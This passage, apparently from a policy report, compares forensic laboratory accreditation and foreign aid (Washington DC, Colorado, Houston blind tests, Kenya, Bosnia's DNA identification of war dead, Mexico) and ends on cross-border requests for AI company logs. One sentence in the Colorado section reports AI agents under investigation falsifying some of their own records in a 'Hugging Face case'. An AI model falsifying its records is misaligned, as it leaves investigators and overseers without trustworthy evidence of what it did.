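Assessors can miss a problem when a laboratory's own staff hide it, as a case in Washington DC shows. Firearms examiners at the city's Department of Forensic Sciences reported that one gun had fired cartridge cases found at two killings in 2015. Prosecutors brought in outside experts, who disagreed. The accreditation body, ANAB, concluded that the laboratory had concealed information from its assessors, and withdrew the laboratory's accreditation in 2021. The city had to send evidence to other laboratories.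 The fingerprint unit regained accreditation only in January 2025, after the biology and chemistry units (DC Department of Forensic Sciences, 2025).

Accreditation was of some use here, because its withdrawal stopped a bad laboratory from issuing more results. But the withdrawal came about six years after the killings, and the assessors learned of the error from people who had re-examined the physical evidence. Withdrawal would also be very disruptive in a country with only one laboratory, whereas Washington could turn to federal and private laboratories nearby.

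In Colorado, the state laboratory was accredited while Yvonne Woods, the DNA scientist whose case worsened the state's backlog, was altering and deleting data. The Colorado Bureau of Investigation found problems in about 1,000 of her cases. The bureau said she had changed the recorded amount of DNA in some samples, which let her skip further tests. It did not find that she had invented matches. A colleague questioned her work in 2018, and the bureau took her off casework, then let her return. The problem came to light in 2023, when an intern on a research project noticed missing data in an old case.

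Colleagues had reviewed Woods's reports, as accreditation requires, and assessors had visited the laboratory many times. But a reviewer who sees only the finished file may not notice that someone has removed a figure from it. A system that kept the instrument's original output where analysts could not edit it would have made her changes much easier to find. AI investigators also need original records that the agents under investigation cannot edit, since in the Hugging Face case the agents falsified some of the records.

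Ordinary proficiency tests would have been unlikely to catch her either, because analysts usually know when they are being tested and can take extra care. The Houston Forensic Science Center tries to avoid this. Its quality staff make up realistic evidence with known answers and slip it in among the real cases. The center is independent and took over from a city laboratory with a disastrous record, whose DNA section closed after an audit in 2002.

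Between 2015 and 2018 the centre submitted 973 blind samples, including drugs, DNA and digital evidence. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests. Blind samples test the whole process from the evidence desk to the final report, including the packaging and paperwork. If an analyst like Woods had chosen to ignore a trace of DNA in a blind sample, the quality staff would have known it was there.

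The firearms results show that a low error rate can also mislead. In blind cases up to 2021, the centre reported no false matches or false exclusions, but examiners called about 40% of the comparisons inconclusive even though each had a correct answer. Because examiners can avoid errors by calling hard cases inconclusive, laboratories should publish their inconclusive results along with their errors. So should the deepfake experts who could not determine whether the recording from Sudan was fake.

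Blind testing takes time away from real cases, and someone outside the analysts' team has to make the samples. For AI incidents, an agency could plant a known fault in a test system, record exactly what happened, and give its investigators the logs as if they came from a real complaint. Making a convincing false case would take skill, but the agency could then easily copy the logs for a second team.

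### Kenya's accreditations and the UN's exercises

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, announced two forensic accreditations in 2026. In July the police received one for their Forensic Evidence Management Unit, which the interior ministry called the first of its kind in Africa. Interior minister Kipchumba Murkomen said it would bring "stronger prosecutions and more convictions", according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

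The certificate came from ANAB, the American body that had withdrawn Washington's accreditation. The ministry did not name the standard in its announcement, but it was most likely ANAB's own rules for evidence stores, not ISO/IEC 17025. ANAB's *AR 3181* sets out how an evidence unit must keep items intact while it packages, receives, stores, moves and disposes of them. A unit applies, ANAB reviews its documents and visits, the unit corrects any failings, and ANAB then decides whether to accredit it and keeps checking afterwards.

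South Africa's overfull storerooms showed the value of good storage, but storage does not make tests accurate, and the police units that do the testing were not yet accredited. *Murkomen hails DCI's new biometric, forensic systems* (Ombati, 2026) lists the chemistry, biology, bomb disposal, and cyber and digital forensics units as still seeking accreditation. ANAB and ICITAP, a US Justice Department programme that helps foreign police, are supporting them. The ministry did not publish the cost of the July accreditation or say who paid for it. Given ICITAP's role in the next stage, American money may have helped, but this is a guess.

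ICITAP has done this elsewhere, and one of its leaflets lists 12 countries with accredited laboratories that it assisted, among them Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico. Donors can pay for a first assessment fairly easily, but the laboratory then has to find money every year for proficiency tests, repeat visits and a quality manager, or its accreditation will lapse.

Kenya's other accreditation, for laboratory tests, went to the Government Chemist, a department that examines suspected poisons, drugs and food. It obtained ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in June from the national body, KENAS, after nearly three years. Ouma (2026), in *Government Chemist formally receives Testing Laboratory Accreditation Certificate*, reports that a senior official said this confirmed the quality of all the department's laboratory services, which would be true only if the certificate listed every one of them. The official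 also asked other public bodies to share the department's laboratories instead of building their own. This is sensible advice because Kenya has to pay for each accreditation separately.

A national accreditation body can save foreign currency and travel, although its certificates are accepted abroad only if other countries recognise it. Kenya has also begun to replace imported proficiency tests. KENAS's *Empowering Quality, Trade, and Digital Security* says that local laboratories no longer depend on expensive suppliers in the Middle East or beyond because KENAS has accredited the Kenya Bureau of Standards as a test provider. That claim is about laboratories in general, and specialist forensic tests may still have to come from abroad.

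For drug analysis, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime fills part of the gap. It runs international collaborative exercises in which laboratories receive the same samples of seized drugs or of biological material such as urine. Each laboratory reports what it finds in the samples, and the office tells it in confidence how it did. Participation is free, so laboratories in poor countries can check whether their answers match those from rich ones. The exercises do not give accreditation, but a laboratory can use its results as evidence when it applies for it.

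An AI version would be cheaper to send out, because every participant could have an exact copy of the logs and no parcel would need to cross a border. It could also start before anyone had agreed on a standard. In its December 2025 newsletter, the regulator for England and Wales describes a similar collaborative exercise in mobile phone location analysis, meant to help units work towards compliance (Forensic Science Regulator, 2025). If 20 laboratories examined the same AI incident and reached six different conclusions, that would be a useful result in itself.

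### Accreditation of laboratories that test AI

By 2026, some AI testing was accredited. iBeta's certificate is one example of ISO/IEC 17025 applied to AI testing, because biometric products such as face recognition now rely heavily on AI. A laboratory can present a face recognition system with thousands of genuine and false faces and count its mistakes. Validation is fairly straightforward because the task is narrow and the right answers are known.

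Some other certificates make it harder to tell what they cover. In August 2025 Poland's national body, the Polish Centre for Accreditation, accredited the testing laboratories of an institute for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. *Certyfikat Akredytacji Laboratorium Badawczego Nr AB 261* (2025) leaves the list of tests to a separate document. Despite the institute's name, the accreditation may be for testing electrical equipment, and a buyer would have to read the list to find out.

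The most prominent case of 2026 came in June, when ANAB accredited an AI inspection laboratory under a different standard, ISO/IEC 17020. The laboratory belongs to the chipmaker NVIDIA and checks robots, autonomous systems and similar machines against safety requirements. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) calls it ANAB's first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI systems. ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies and leaves more room for professional judgment than ISO/IEC 17025, which is for testing laboratories. England and Wales use ISO/IEC 17020 for crime scenes. It may suit AI incidents better too, since an investigator often has to reconstruct a single event from whatever records survive.

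The NVIDIA laboratory inspects products that other companies build with NVIDIA's own safety system, Halos. ANSI, ANAB's parent organisation, nevertheless presents the laboratory as a step towards independent assurance. This arrangement may work for checking a robot before sale, but after an accident in which NVIDIA's technology might be at fault, a court would want an inspector from outside NVIDIA.

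A government laboratory for AI incidents could seek ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation now for some of its work, such as copying disks, checking hashes and extracting an agent's logs. Digital forensics units already do similar work, and the laboratory can test its methods on systems whose contents it knows. It would struggle to get accreditation for explaining why a model acted as it did, because applicants have to show assessors how often their method gives the wrong answer. There are few cases in which anyone knows the correct explanation for a model's behaviour, so the laboratory would have little to test its method against.

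## Foreign assistance: the Western Balkans and Mexico

Foreign donors have also paid for much larger forensic projects than Brazil's free software or Kenya's accreditations. After the wars in the former Yugoslavia, an international body itself did most of the DNA testing to identify the dead. In Mexico, the United States trained and equipped the country's own laboratories. Most of the Balkan work took place in Bosnia and Herzegovina ("Bosnia" below), which, like Mexico, is an upper-middle-income country.

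### Why clothing and documents failed

The wars of the 1990s left about 40,000 people missing, some 31,000 of them in Bosnia. The International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) began at a meeting of the G7 in Lyon in 1996 (Huffine, Crews and colleagues, 2004, *A DNA-Led Identification Program for the Former Yugoslavia*).

At first, forensic doctors used traditional methods to identify victims, comparing teeth, X-rays and height with what was known about the missing and asking relatives to recognise clothes, jewellery or a face. These methods can work when there are few bodies and investigators know roughly who the victims were. *Identification of skeletal remains in Croatia and Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Primorac, Anđelinović and colleagues, 2024) describes 59 victims from graves near Kupres, in western Bosnia. Experts identified 35 of them, requiring at least two methods to agree each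 time.

The same methods failed at Srebrenica, where about 8,000 people died in the genocide of July 1995. Later that year, most of the original mass graves were dug up and the remains reburied elsewhere, which scattered and mixed the bones. Huffine, Kešetovic and Rizvic (2004), in *Identification of the Missing From Srebrenica*, count about 6,500 body bags. Only about 1,800 held a complete body, another 1,950 held part of one person, and the rest held bones from several people.

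Between 1996 and 2000, experts identified just 73 of the missing from this area. In 33 of those cases, they needed a DNA test to confirm a suspected identity. Bosnia had to send DNA samples abroad, and results often took more than a year.

When ICMP later had thousands of DNA results, its staff could check the older methods against them. Relatives who thought they recognised clothing or belongings in photographs from Srebrenica were wrong more than 77% of the time. Some bodies had another person's identity card in a pocket. The error rate is probably lower in easier cases, such as a recent burial in a single grave.

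### Matching bones to families

An investigator would normally form an idea of who a dead person was and then use a DNA test to confirm or reject it. ICMP reversed the order. Its science director, Parsons, in *DNA-Led Human Identification*, describes a method that needs no suspected identity:

1. Staff take blood from relatives of the missing, and a laboratory makes a DNA profile of each relative.
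2. Anthropologists sort the remains and cut a sample, preferably from a thigh bone or a tooth, where DNA survives well.
3. A laboratory extracts the surviving DNA and makes a profile from the same loci.
4. A computer program compares each bone profile with all the families in the database.
5. A forensic doctor considers the match alongside the other evidence and makes the formal identification.

In 1999 nobody knew whether DNA testing could identify the remains of tens of thousands of people. Laboratories that tested old bones mostly used mitochondrial DNA, which survives well because each cell has thousands of copies. But unrelated people can share the same mitochondrial type. Scientists at the International Commission on Missing Persons (ICMP) found a way to obtain ordinary forensic DNA profiles from most of the bones they tested.

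Matching a missing person to a relative is harder than matching an offender to a crime scene, because a mother's profile differs from her son's. Everyone has two values at each locus, one from each parent. A missing man therefore shares at least one value with his mother at every locus, barring rare mutations, but a stranger may share one too. Suppose each locus has ten equally common values and the mother has two different ones at each. A stranger would share at least one of hers at a given locus 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²), and about one stranger in 4.5 million would do so at all 15 loci (0.36 to the power of 15).

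Even a small chance of a false match matters when there are many comparisons. According to ICMP's *Stocktaking Report* (2026), Bosnian authorities have supplied 54,646 samples from remains, and relatives have given usable blood for 24,663 missing people. Comparing every sample with every missing person's relatives would involve about 1.35 billion pairs and produce roughly 300 false matches if ICMP had only one parent for each missing person. With both parents, a stranger would have to share one value with each parent at every locus. This happens about 8% of the time at a single locus, so chance matches would practically disappear. ICMP usually asks for blood from two or more close relatives. Even blood from both parents cannot show which of two missing brothers a sample came from, so investigators then need other evidence, such as age.

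ICMP started collecting blood in July 2000 and opened its first Bosnian DNA laboratory in May 2001. On 16 November 2001 it found its first DNA match, for a 15-year-old boy who had disappeared from Srebrenica. By the summer of 2002 DNA was helping to identify 100 to 150 Srebrenica victims every month, compared with a total of 73 in the previous five years. Investigators had no earlier lead for the vast majority of them. The laboratories gained ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation in 2007, and courts accepted their results in major war crimes trials.

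### Three quarters of the missing

Bosnia has accounted for about three quarters of its missing. ICMP's DNA matches cover 15,716 people, and by 2000 investigators had identified around 8,000 using traditional methods. The share across the former Yugoslavia is above 75%, according to Federalna's *ICMP* (2026). Primorac and colleagues write that no other post-war country has equalled Bosnia's result.

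Bosnia consists mainly of two self-governing parts, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Republika Srpska, which were on opposite sides of the war. The share of missing people identified is almost the same in both, at 75% and 76%. Families might have doubted the results if either side had run the laboratory, so an outside body had an advantage unrelated to its equipment. The share varies much more between districts. By June 2026 it was 91% for Srebrenica but 59% for Upper Podrinje, also in the east. This gap may reflect how many remains have been found, since a laboratory can test only those.

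About 7,500 people are still missing in Bosnia, and the country's morgues hold more than 2,000 sets of unidentified remains. In November 2026 Bosnia's Missing Persons Institute began a new review of 12 morgues, according to the *Sarajevo Times* (Fazlic 2026). An ICMP review of 3,583 cases between 2013 and 2018 produced only 121 new identifications, so the new review may not produce many either. Saliha Đuderija, who chairs the institute's board, told the Bosnian news site Detektor (2025) that the institute had blood samples for about 30% of the unidentified cases. Some families have nobody left to give blood, and others no longer want to.

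Some of the remaining cases result from misidentifications made before DNA testing. Milena Kulina spent 12 years visiting a grave that did not contain her son. The family had identified the body at night, from a tattoo. Her other children later gave blood in the hope of finding their father, and it matched their brother's remains in a morgue. A mistake like this affects two families, because someone else's relative is in the grave.

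Đuderija says that around 6,000 traditional identifications could be wrong and that investigators retest 50 to 100 cases a year (Detektor, 2026). At that rate, checking them all would take 60 to 120 years. Most may well be correct, but nobody can confirm them unless families agree to reopen cases they thought were settled.

The EU gave ICMP €2 million for work in Bosnia up to December 2015, and the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina announced another grant of €3 million over three years. Sweden, Britain and the United States also contributed, so the full cost was considerably higher than the EU's grants.

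### A laboratory waiting for two experts

Bosnian scientists did much of this work. Many of their colleagues had left during the war, so the first DNA laboratories needed new teams. The laboratories started in renovated rooms at existing institutions such as Sarajevo's genetics institute. Keeping the scientists' skills in national institutions has been harder.

ICMP supported the creation of the Missing Persons Institute in 2005. Bosnia now has a law on missing persons, a central record of them, and case software that ICMP handed over to the institute. But in 2017 ICMP moved its laboratory system from Bosnia to The Hague. Sarajevo Times reported in *DNA Laboratory of ICMP moved from BiH to the Netherlands?* (2017) that ICMP donated older equipment to Bosnian institutions and promised to keep testing free for the country.

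The EU and ICMP have since tried to build a replacement at the state forensic agency. The EU paid to renovate and equip the rooms, while ICMP trained staff in The Hague and helped write the procedures. In July 2026 the EU handed over specialised equipment worth €138,600, according to Federalna's *Evropska unija podržava jačanje domaćih kapaciteta za identifikaciju DNK* (2026). But the laboratory cannot take over the testing of remains until the agency hires at least two more DNA experts.

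Detektor reported in October 2025 that the agency was already waiting for the Council of Ministers, the national government, to approve the hiring of two DNA experts. Two salaries are a small expense for a state, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Đuderija says people treat the matter as political rather than professional.

The shortage goes beyond DNA. In 2024 ICMP's experts made more than 120 visits to help at exhumations and in morgues. Prosecutors also sent ICMP nearly 90 enquiries about cases and samples, though Samira Krehić, who runs its Balkan programme, says ICMP should not even hold that information. Bosnia has no national institute of forensic medicine and lacks courses to train the anthropologists and archaeologists it needs. Taking over the work is a condition in the country's talks on joining the EU, which should encourage the government to act. Free testing in The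 Hague may have the opposite effect, because ministers would have to explain themselves to families only if testing stopped.

### Laboratories ahead of their laws

The search for the dead also left the region with people who could work on ordinary criminal cases. *Forensic DNA databases in Western Balkan region* (Marjanović, Konjhodžić and colleagues, 2011) counted more than 20 working DNA laboratories there, including those in neighbouring Slovenia and Croatia, but the laws had not kept up.

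Serbia had six laboratories but no national DNA database. When one laboratory had a profile from an unknown offender, an investigative judge sent it to all the others, which compared it with their own records. Bosnian law covered forensic DNA in four paragraphs. The justice ministry drafted a new law without consulting forensic scientists, and it failed in Parliament in 2010. Slovenia had passed its database law in 1998, and by 2011 it had more than 3,000 matches between profiles from crime scenes and other profiles. Montenegro had about a dozen matches, but its police laboratory had been working independently for less than two years.

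Donors can provide a laboratory faster than a parliament can agree on whose DNA to keep. The Federation's interior ministry had recently set up its laboratory through an EU programme. The state forensic agency now has a similar problem, because the EU can buy instruments but cannot approve staff positions. Marjanović and colleagues also recommended that police never search the DNA profiles of families who gave blood to find their dead. Without that protection, relatives might stop giving samples.

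### Mexico's accredited laboratories

In Mexico, the American aid programme aimed instead to fight drug trafficking and strengthen the rule of law. This programme, the Mérida Initiative, was an agreement between the two governments that ran from 2008 to 2021. The Bicentennial Framework then replaced it. GAO's *U.S. Assistance to Mexico* (2023) puts the total since 2008 at over $3 billion, which paid for helicopters, police dogs and border scanners as well as laboratories. Support for laboratories was part of a group of criminal justice projects that together received $129.6 million in the financial years 2019 to 2021.

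Since 2009 the State Department has paid ICITAP, the Justice Department programme that also helps Kenya's police, to work with Mexican laboratories. The help was timely because Mexico was moving between 2008 and 2016 to a system in which lawyers argue cases in oral trials, so forensic experts increasingly had to defend their findings in court.

ICITAP evaluated laboratories, trained and mentored their staff, and prepared them for accreditation. It concentrated on genetics, chemistry, firearms, fingerprints, disputed documents and crime scenes. The United States also donated equipment, including instruments that show what seized drugs contain. It is hard to say how many laboratories gained accreditation. The sources for the main counts are ANAB's *Forensic Labs Accredited Through Merida Initiative* (2017), the U.S. Department of Justice, and a State Department database that GAO consulted:

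| Period | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2017 | 27 | Laboratories in four states | ANAB |
| Up to 2018 or later | 74 | "Forensic specialties" in 13 states and the federal government | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 2019 to 2021 | 114 | Laboratories that ICITAP supported to accreditation | GAO |

A "laboratory" in these figures may be one department of a larger institution. A U.S. Department of Justice announcement mentions six federal laboratories in its headline, but the text lists six accredited disciplines, three of them in Jalisco. If the State Department's database counts laboratories the same way, and each institution had all six disciplines accredited, the 114 laboratories would belong to only 19 institutions. The counts also do not show how many laboratories have kept their accreditation.

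ICITAP did train Mexicans to keep laboratories up to standard. In 2022 it trained 91 internal auditors, who check laboratories in their own states, and added 30 local instructors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's post *Mexico*. Mexican assessors working for ANAB carried out 44 technical assessments that year, some of them in the United States. Accreditation costs less because they can assess laboratories in Mexico without interpreters or international flights. Another 21 Mexican experts took the auditor course in February 2026.

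The department that runs the programme published these posts, so they describe its successes. Still, a group of assessors competent enough to inspect American laboratories is stronger evidence of lasting skill than a certificate. Guanajuato's laboratories, which State Department officials call a "center of excellence", now also train forensic staff from other states.

### What the audits found

GAO criticised the management of the aid for years. In 2010 it recommended that the State Department measure outcomes. The department was counting the Mexican officials it had trained, but not measuring what the training achieved. Fox News reported an example from the 2010 audit, in which the United States spent $250,000 training a unit of Mexican investigators that was then disbanded.

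By 2023 the State Department had defined its goals under the new agreement and how they fitted together. But it had not specified which projects would achieve them, which indicators it would use to track progress, or how it would evaluate the results. GAO therefore judged that the department met two of five requirements for assessing progress. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations, and at the time of a later update GAO was still monitoring the open ones.

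GAO found that nobody could tell whether the aid had worked. It made a similar criticism of domestic DNA grants.

State Department officials said they would not help laboratories in states that lacked the resources to keep them running or to use equipment effectively. This rule is a sensible way to avoid the idle machines seen in South Africa, but it also made success easier to achieve. The accredited laboratories were probably in better-run states to begin with, so their later performance cannot all be credited to the aid. The states with the weakest forensic services may have received no help at all.

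### Why accredited laboratories may not solve more crimes

Mexico's forensic services still held around 52,000 unidentified bodies when Mexico Business News published *Mexico Pursues International Forensic Credibility*. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran a separate programme for identifying remains, reported that one laboratory it supported had identified 30 missing people. By 2002, ICMP's laboratories were identifying several times that number each month. The comparison is harsh, because ICMP was much larger and had a single purpose, while most American forensic aid to Mexico was for prosecutions. But a donor who looked only at accreditations would not notice the difference in how many people were identified.

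Mexico's murder rate rose from 8 per 100,000 people in 2007 to 28 in 2021, and the State Department describes prosecution rates for all crimes as extremely low. Better laboratories could hardly have prevented the rise in killings, which had many causes. They might have helped prosecutors convict more killers, but the published results do not show whether they did.

Low demand for laboratory work is probably one reason for the poor results. According to Mexico's statistics institute, 93% of crimes in 2021 went unreported. Laboratories normally receive no evidence from those crimes, so even a perfect laboratory could directly affect only the other 7%. Underreporting explains less about murder, which is harder to hide. In murder cases, the laboratory needs a detective who collects the evidence and a prosecutor who wants the result. Cleveland's task force had similar trouble after its laboratory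 finished testing, even though its courts had far more resources.

Weak independence may matter as well. In Puebla, Morelos and Guanajuato, the laboratories belong to the offices of the state attorneys general, who also prosecute. Laboratory staff may feel pressure to support a case, or a corrupt colleague may ignore their accurate report. The State Department's human rights report for 2022 said that some Mexican officials were complicit with organised crime and rarely faced prosecution. Accreditation requires a laboratory to manage threats to its impartiality, but the assessors have no power over what prosecutors do with its findings. GAO listed corruption among the obstacles but did not compare independent laboratories with others, so how much independence matters is unknown.

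The evidence on staff turnover comes mostly from the police. Besides the disbanded unit, Mexico abolished its whole Federal Police in 2019, after the United States had spent years training and equipping it. The National Guard, which replaced it, cooperated less with the United States. A laboratory that lost its trained analysts would also lose the benefit of their training, though local instructors could train their replacements.

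Counting certificates hides the other problems, because a busy laboratory whose reports lead to trials and an idle one with good paperwork each add one to the total. But it cannot by itself leave a murder unsolved. Low demand seems the strongest of the four explanations, because it limits results before a laboratory receives any evidence. A donor could test this explanation cheaply by recording how many reports prosecutors requested, how long each took, and how many they used in court.

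ICITAP highlights one murder case, *United States v. Meza*, in which it says its training strengthened the Mexican forensic evidence. That is a real benefit, but ICITAP chose the example, and one success does not show how often other cases end the same way.

### Testing for a country or teaching it to test

The two programmes can be compared like this:

| | Bosnia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Identify the war dead | Fight drug trafficking and strengthen the courts |
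| Money | Grants from several donors, including €3 million over three years from the EU | Over $3 billion for all security aid, with laboratories receiving a part |
| Method | An international body tested for the country | American trainers prepared Mexican laboratories for accreditation |
| Result | 15,716 people matched by DNA | 114 laboratories accredited in three years, with an unknown effect on crimes solved |
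| What lasted | The identifications, a central record and case software | Local auditors, instructors and assessors |

Testing for a country gives results sooner. ICMP could choose one method, keep all the profiles in one database and apply the same quality rules to every sample. It could also work for both sides of a recent war. But the country may still need the service decades later, as Bosnia does.

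This arrangement suits a task that can be finished. The number of people who went missing in the war is not growing, so a foreign laboratory could in principle complete the work and leave. Crime continues, so a state that sent all its evidence abroad would depend on the foreign laboratory indefinitely. Teaching is therefore the better choice for everyday casework, even though it takes longer and its results depend on police, prosecutors and courts that the teachers do not control.

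Croatia, now a high-income country, took a middle course. At a hospital laboratory in Split, Croatian scientists, helped by American colleagues, made the first DNA identifications of victims from the region's mass graves. At first their tests succeeded in only 20% to 25% of cases, but better methods raised this to 85%. By 2005 Croatian experts had identified 2,944 of 3,502 exhumed bodies, and about 40% of the identifications needed DNA. The foreign help left Croatia with a laboratory that could continue the work. Bosnia might not have managed the same, because Croatia had far fewer bodies to identify and a functioning university hospital.

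A donor that starts by doing a country's testing could agree with the government at the outset which posts the government will fund and when government staff will take over. If ICMP enforced such an agreement by stopping free testing until Bosnia hired two experts, the families would suffer for a decision they did not make. Holding back the equipment until the government had approved the posts would be easier.

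Investigating AI incidents is more like investigating crime than identifying war dead, because new cases will keep arriving. Like ICMP, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force has experts abroad do the analysis. With AI incidents, a country could more easily get both this service and training, because local staff could analyze copies of the same logs as the foreign experts and compare conclusions before anyone relied on them.

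### What the aid cuts did

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump froze foreign aid, and within weeks his administration dismantled USAID. The United States had been the world's largest funder of efforts to find disappeared people, according to palabra's *The shutdown of USAID trumps the search for Latin America's desaparecidos*. USAID had supported ICMP for years and had also supported the Mexican laboratory that made the 30 identifications.

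Small groups that gather evidence were among the first to suffer. Justice Info's *US aid freeze* reports that millions of dollars for such work were frozen in the first two weeks. The head of one Syrian organisation told OPB (2025) that the loss of USAID money had limited all its activities, including recording testimony from people released from the former government's prisons. Delays can do permanent damage because witnesses die or move away and their memories fade.

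ICMP kept running. It maintained programmes in Ukraine, the South Caucasus, the Western Balkans and Syria throughout 2025, according to ICMP (2026). Having several donors presumably helped. In Bosnia, associations of families nevertheless feared that international support would end and the search would stop, as Augustinović reported in August 2025 in *Šta koči identifikaciju nestalih u BiH?*

ICITAP's programme in Mexico, which the State Department funds, also survived. In April 2026 its staff met senior officials from Puebla, Morelos and Guanajuato to discuss more help with opioid detection and digital forensics, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Mexico* (2026). The department justified the work partly by its benefit to American national security. Forensic aid that served the donor's fight against drugs seems to have been safer than aid for finding the disappeared, although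 two programmes are not enough to establish a pattern.

European money comes with conditions too. On the day Bosnia's forensic agency received its new equipment, Federalna also reported that the EU would redirect Bosnia's reform funds to other Balkan countries because Bosnia had not made the required reforms.

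## Getting evidence from an AI company in another country

A DNA laboratory normally receives its samples from local police. In an AI incident, a foreign company often holds the logs and the model, and an investigator has to ask for them through whatever channels the two countries share. The fastest channels could take days or weeks and the slowest could take most of a year, but the main AI companies delete many logs after 30 days.

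Treaties on sharing evidence mostly serve criminal investigations. A regulator who wants to know why an agent failed but doesn't suspect a crime usually has to rely on the company's cooperation or on local law.

### Asking the company directly

The simplest route is to ask the company directly. OpenAI (2026) accepts government requests through a web portal. The request must identify the account unambiguously and state which records the investigator wants and for what period. American police need a subpoena or similar order for account details and a warrant for prompts and answers.

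OpenAI says it "may" disclose data to other countries if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure fits US law, human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. A voluntary answer will probably contain only a name, email address and payment records, because US law generally stops communications companies from giving the content of messages to foreign governments. OpenAI makes an exception for emergencies, but only if someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, which excludes most fraud. Unless the law forbids it, OpenAI also normally tells the user before it discloses anything, which could warn a suspect.

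Anthropic also requires valid legal process. If the request concerns a business customer, the company generally asks the investigator to approach that customer first. This is reasonable if the customer is a bank, for example, but it doesn't help an investigator who suspects the customer.

Neither company promises an answer within a set time. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) includes a small survey of judicial authorities in 13 countries outside the EU, including Bosnia, Serbia and Mexico. Of those surveyed, 62% reported difficulty working out how and where to send direct requests to companies, and 38% said companies took too long to answer. Ten of the 13 countries allow direct requests, and eight of those confirmed that their courts can accept the results as evidence. Moldova's authorities don't send direct requests to foreign companies.

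### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly counts of requests. In the table, the second number in each pair is how many requests led to disclosure. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives only the requests received in 2026.

| Company and period | Account details | Content | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 / 43 | 13 / 10 | 1 / 1 |
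| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 / 146 | 75 / 62 | 10 / 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 requests in eighteen months. That is still far below the roughly 250,000 requests that Google and Meta received from EU authorities in 2024, according to Europol and Eurojust. The table excludes US national security requests, which the companies report separately.

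OpenAI and Anthropic do not say in their reports which countries asked for data, so outsiders cannot tell whether any lower-income state has ever obtained a log, or how often the companies refused such states. Google and Meta publish their figures by country, so OpenAI and Anthropic could presumably do the same.

### Treaty requests

If a company will not disclose data voluntarily, the traditional alternative is a mutual legal assistance treaty, in which two governments agree to gather evidence for each other's criminal cases. A request for a conversation held by a US company goes through five steps:

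1. The investigator drafts a request describing the crime, the account and the records.
2. The country's central authority, usually its justice ministry, sends the request to the US Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.
3. That office checks it against US law. For content, the request must show probable cause to believe that the records contain evidence of a crime.
4. A US prosecutor obtains a warrant from a judge and serves it on the company.
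5. The company gives the data to the US authorities, who send it to the foreign ministry of justice or other central authority.

The whole process takes about ten months on average, according to an older, widely quoted figure. PolicyRisk's reference page *Mutual Legal Assistance Treaties (MLATs)* gives 12 to 24 months.

Staff shortages explain some of the delay. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) reports that lawyers in the office that handles these requests had an average of 264 cases each in 2013. Congress did not provide the extra money the department wanted for the office in 2015, so the department made a one-time transfer of $13.5 million from elsewhere. Managers then hesitated to fill permanent posts with temporary money, a problem American DNA laboratories have also had. The department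 also spent $3.57 million on a case-tracking system that it never finished. Permanent funding came in the 2019 financial year, but staff kept leaving. Training and a public website would be a cheap way to help poorer states, and the auditors thought they could reduce the number of foreign requests that failed to meet US legal standards.

PolicyRisk puts the number of US treaties at about 60, so roughly two thirds of the world's countries have none. Those countries can sometimes rely on a multilateral convention. Otherwise, their courts can send US courts formal requests called letters rogatory, which the United States has no treaty duty to answer.

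Data is often gone by the time authorities request it. In a survey by Europol and Eurojust, 41% of the EU judicial authorities who responded had encountered this problem, 16% had not, and the rest had made no such requests in 2024. Of those who had made requests, 72% had encountered it. Outside the EU, 38% of respondents reported the problem, but only about 21 people answered.

### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

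The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows a much faster route. It lets the US government make agreements under which a partner country's authorities can send orders directly to American companies. No US prosecutor or judge has to approve each order, so an answer could arrive within days or weeks. OpenAI recognises such orders in its policy.

The first two agreements under the US CLOUD Act, with Britain and Australia, took effect in 2022 and 2024. Both countries are rich. A partner must satisfy the US Attorney General that its law protects privacy and civil liberties, and Congress can object. Orders for data must concern serious crime and cannot target Americans. A small state could pass suitable laws and still struggle to persuade the US government that an agreement was worth the time to negotiate.

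Countries without an agreement may not benefit indirectly from a shorter treaty queue either. The auditors expected these agreements to add to the workload of the office that handles the queue.

### The Budapest Convention and its protocol

The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, that countries elsewhere can also join. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties in June 2026, including Benin, Cameroon, Rwanda and Sierra Leone, which had joined since late 2023. Countries outside the Council need an invitation to join. Kenya, Malawi and Mozambique had been invited but had not yet joined.

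For AI evidence, the convention's main benefit is quick preservation. Each member has a 24-hour contact point that can arrange for a company to set data aside while a treaty request follows. The convention doesn't make the treaty request itself any faster. Members can also give their own authorities the power to order account details from a foreign company that offers services in their territory. These orders are hard to enforce if the company has no staff or assets there.

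The convention's Second Additional Protocol would let authorities order account details directly from a company in another member state. If the company did not comply within 30 days, the authorities could ask its government to enforce the order. Obtaining conversations would still require a request between governments. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, 52 states have signed it and four have ratified it: Serbia, Japan, Hungary and, in April 2026, Costa Rica. It needs five ratifications to take effect (Global Security Mag, 2022). Even then, authorities could not use it to order details from OpenAI or Anthropic until the United States, which has signed it, also ratifies it.

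### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

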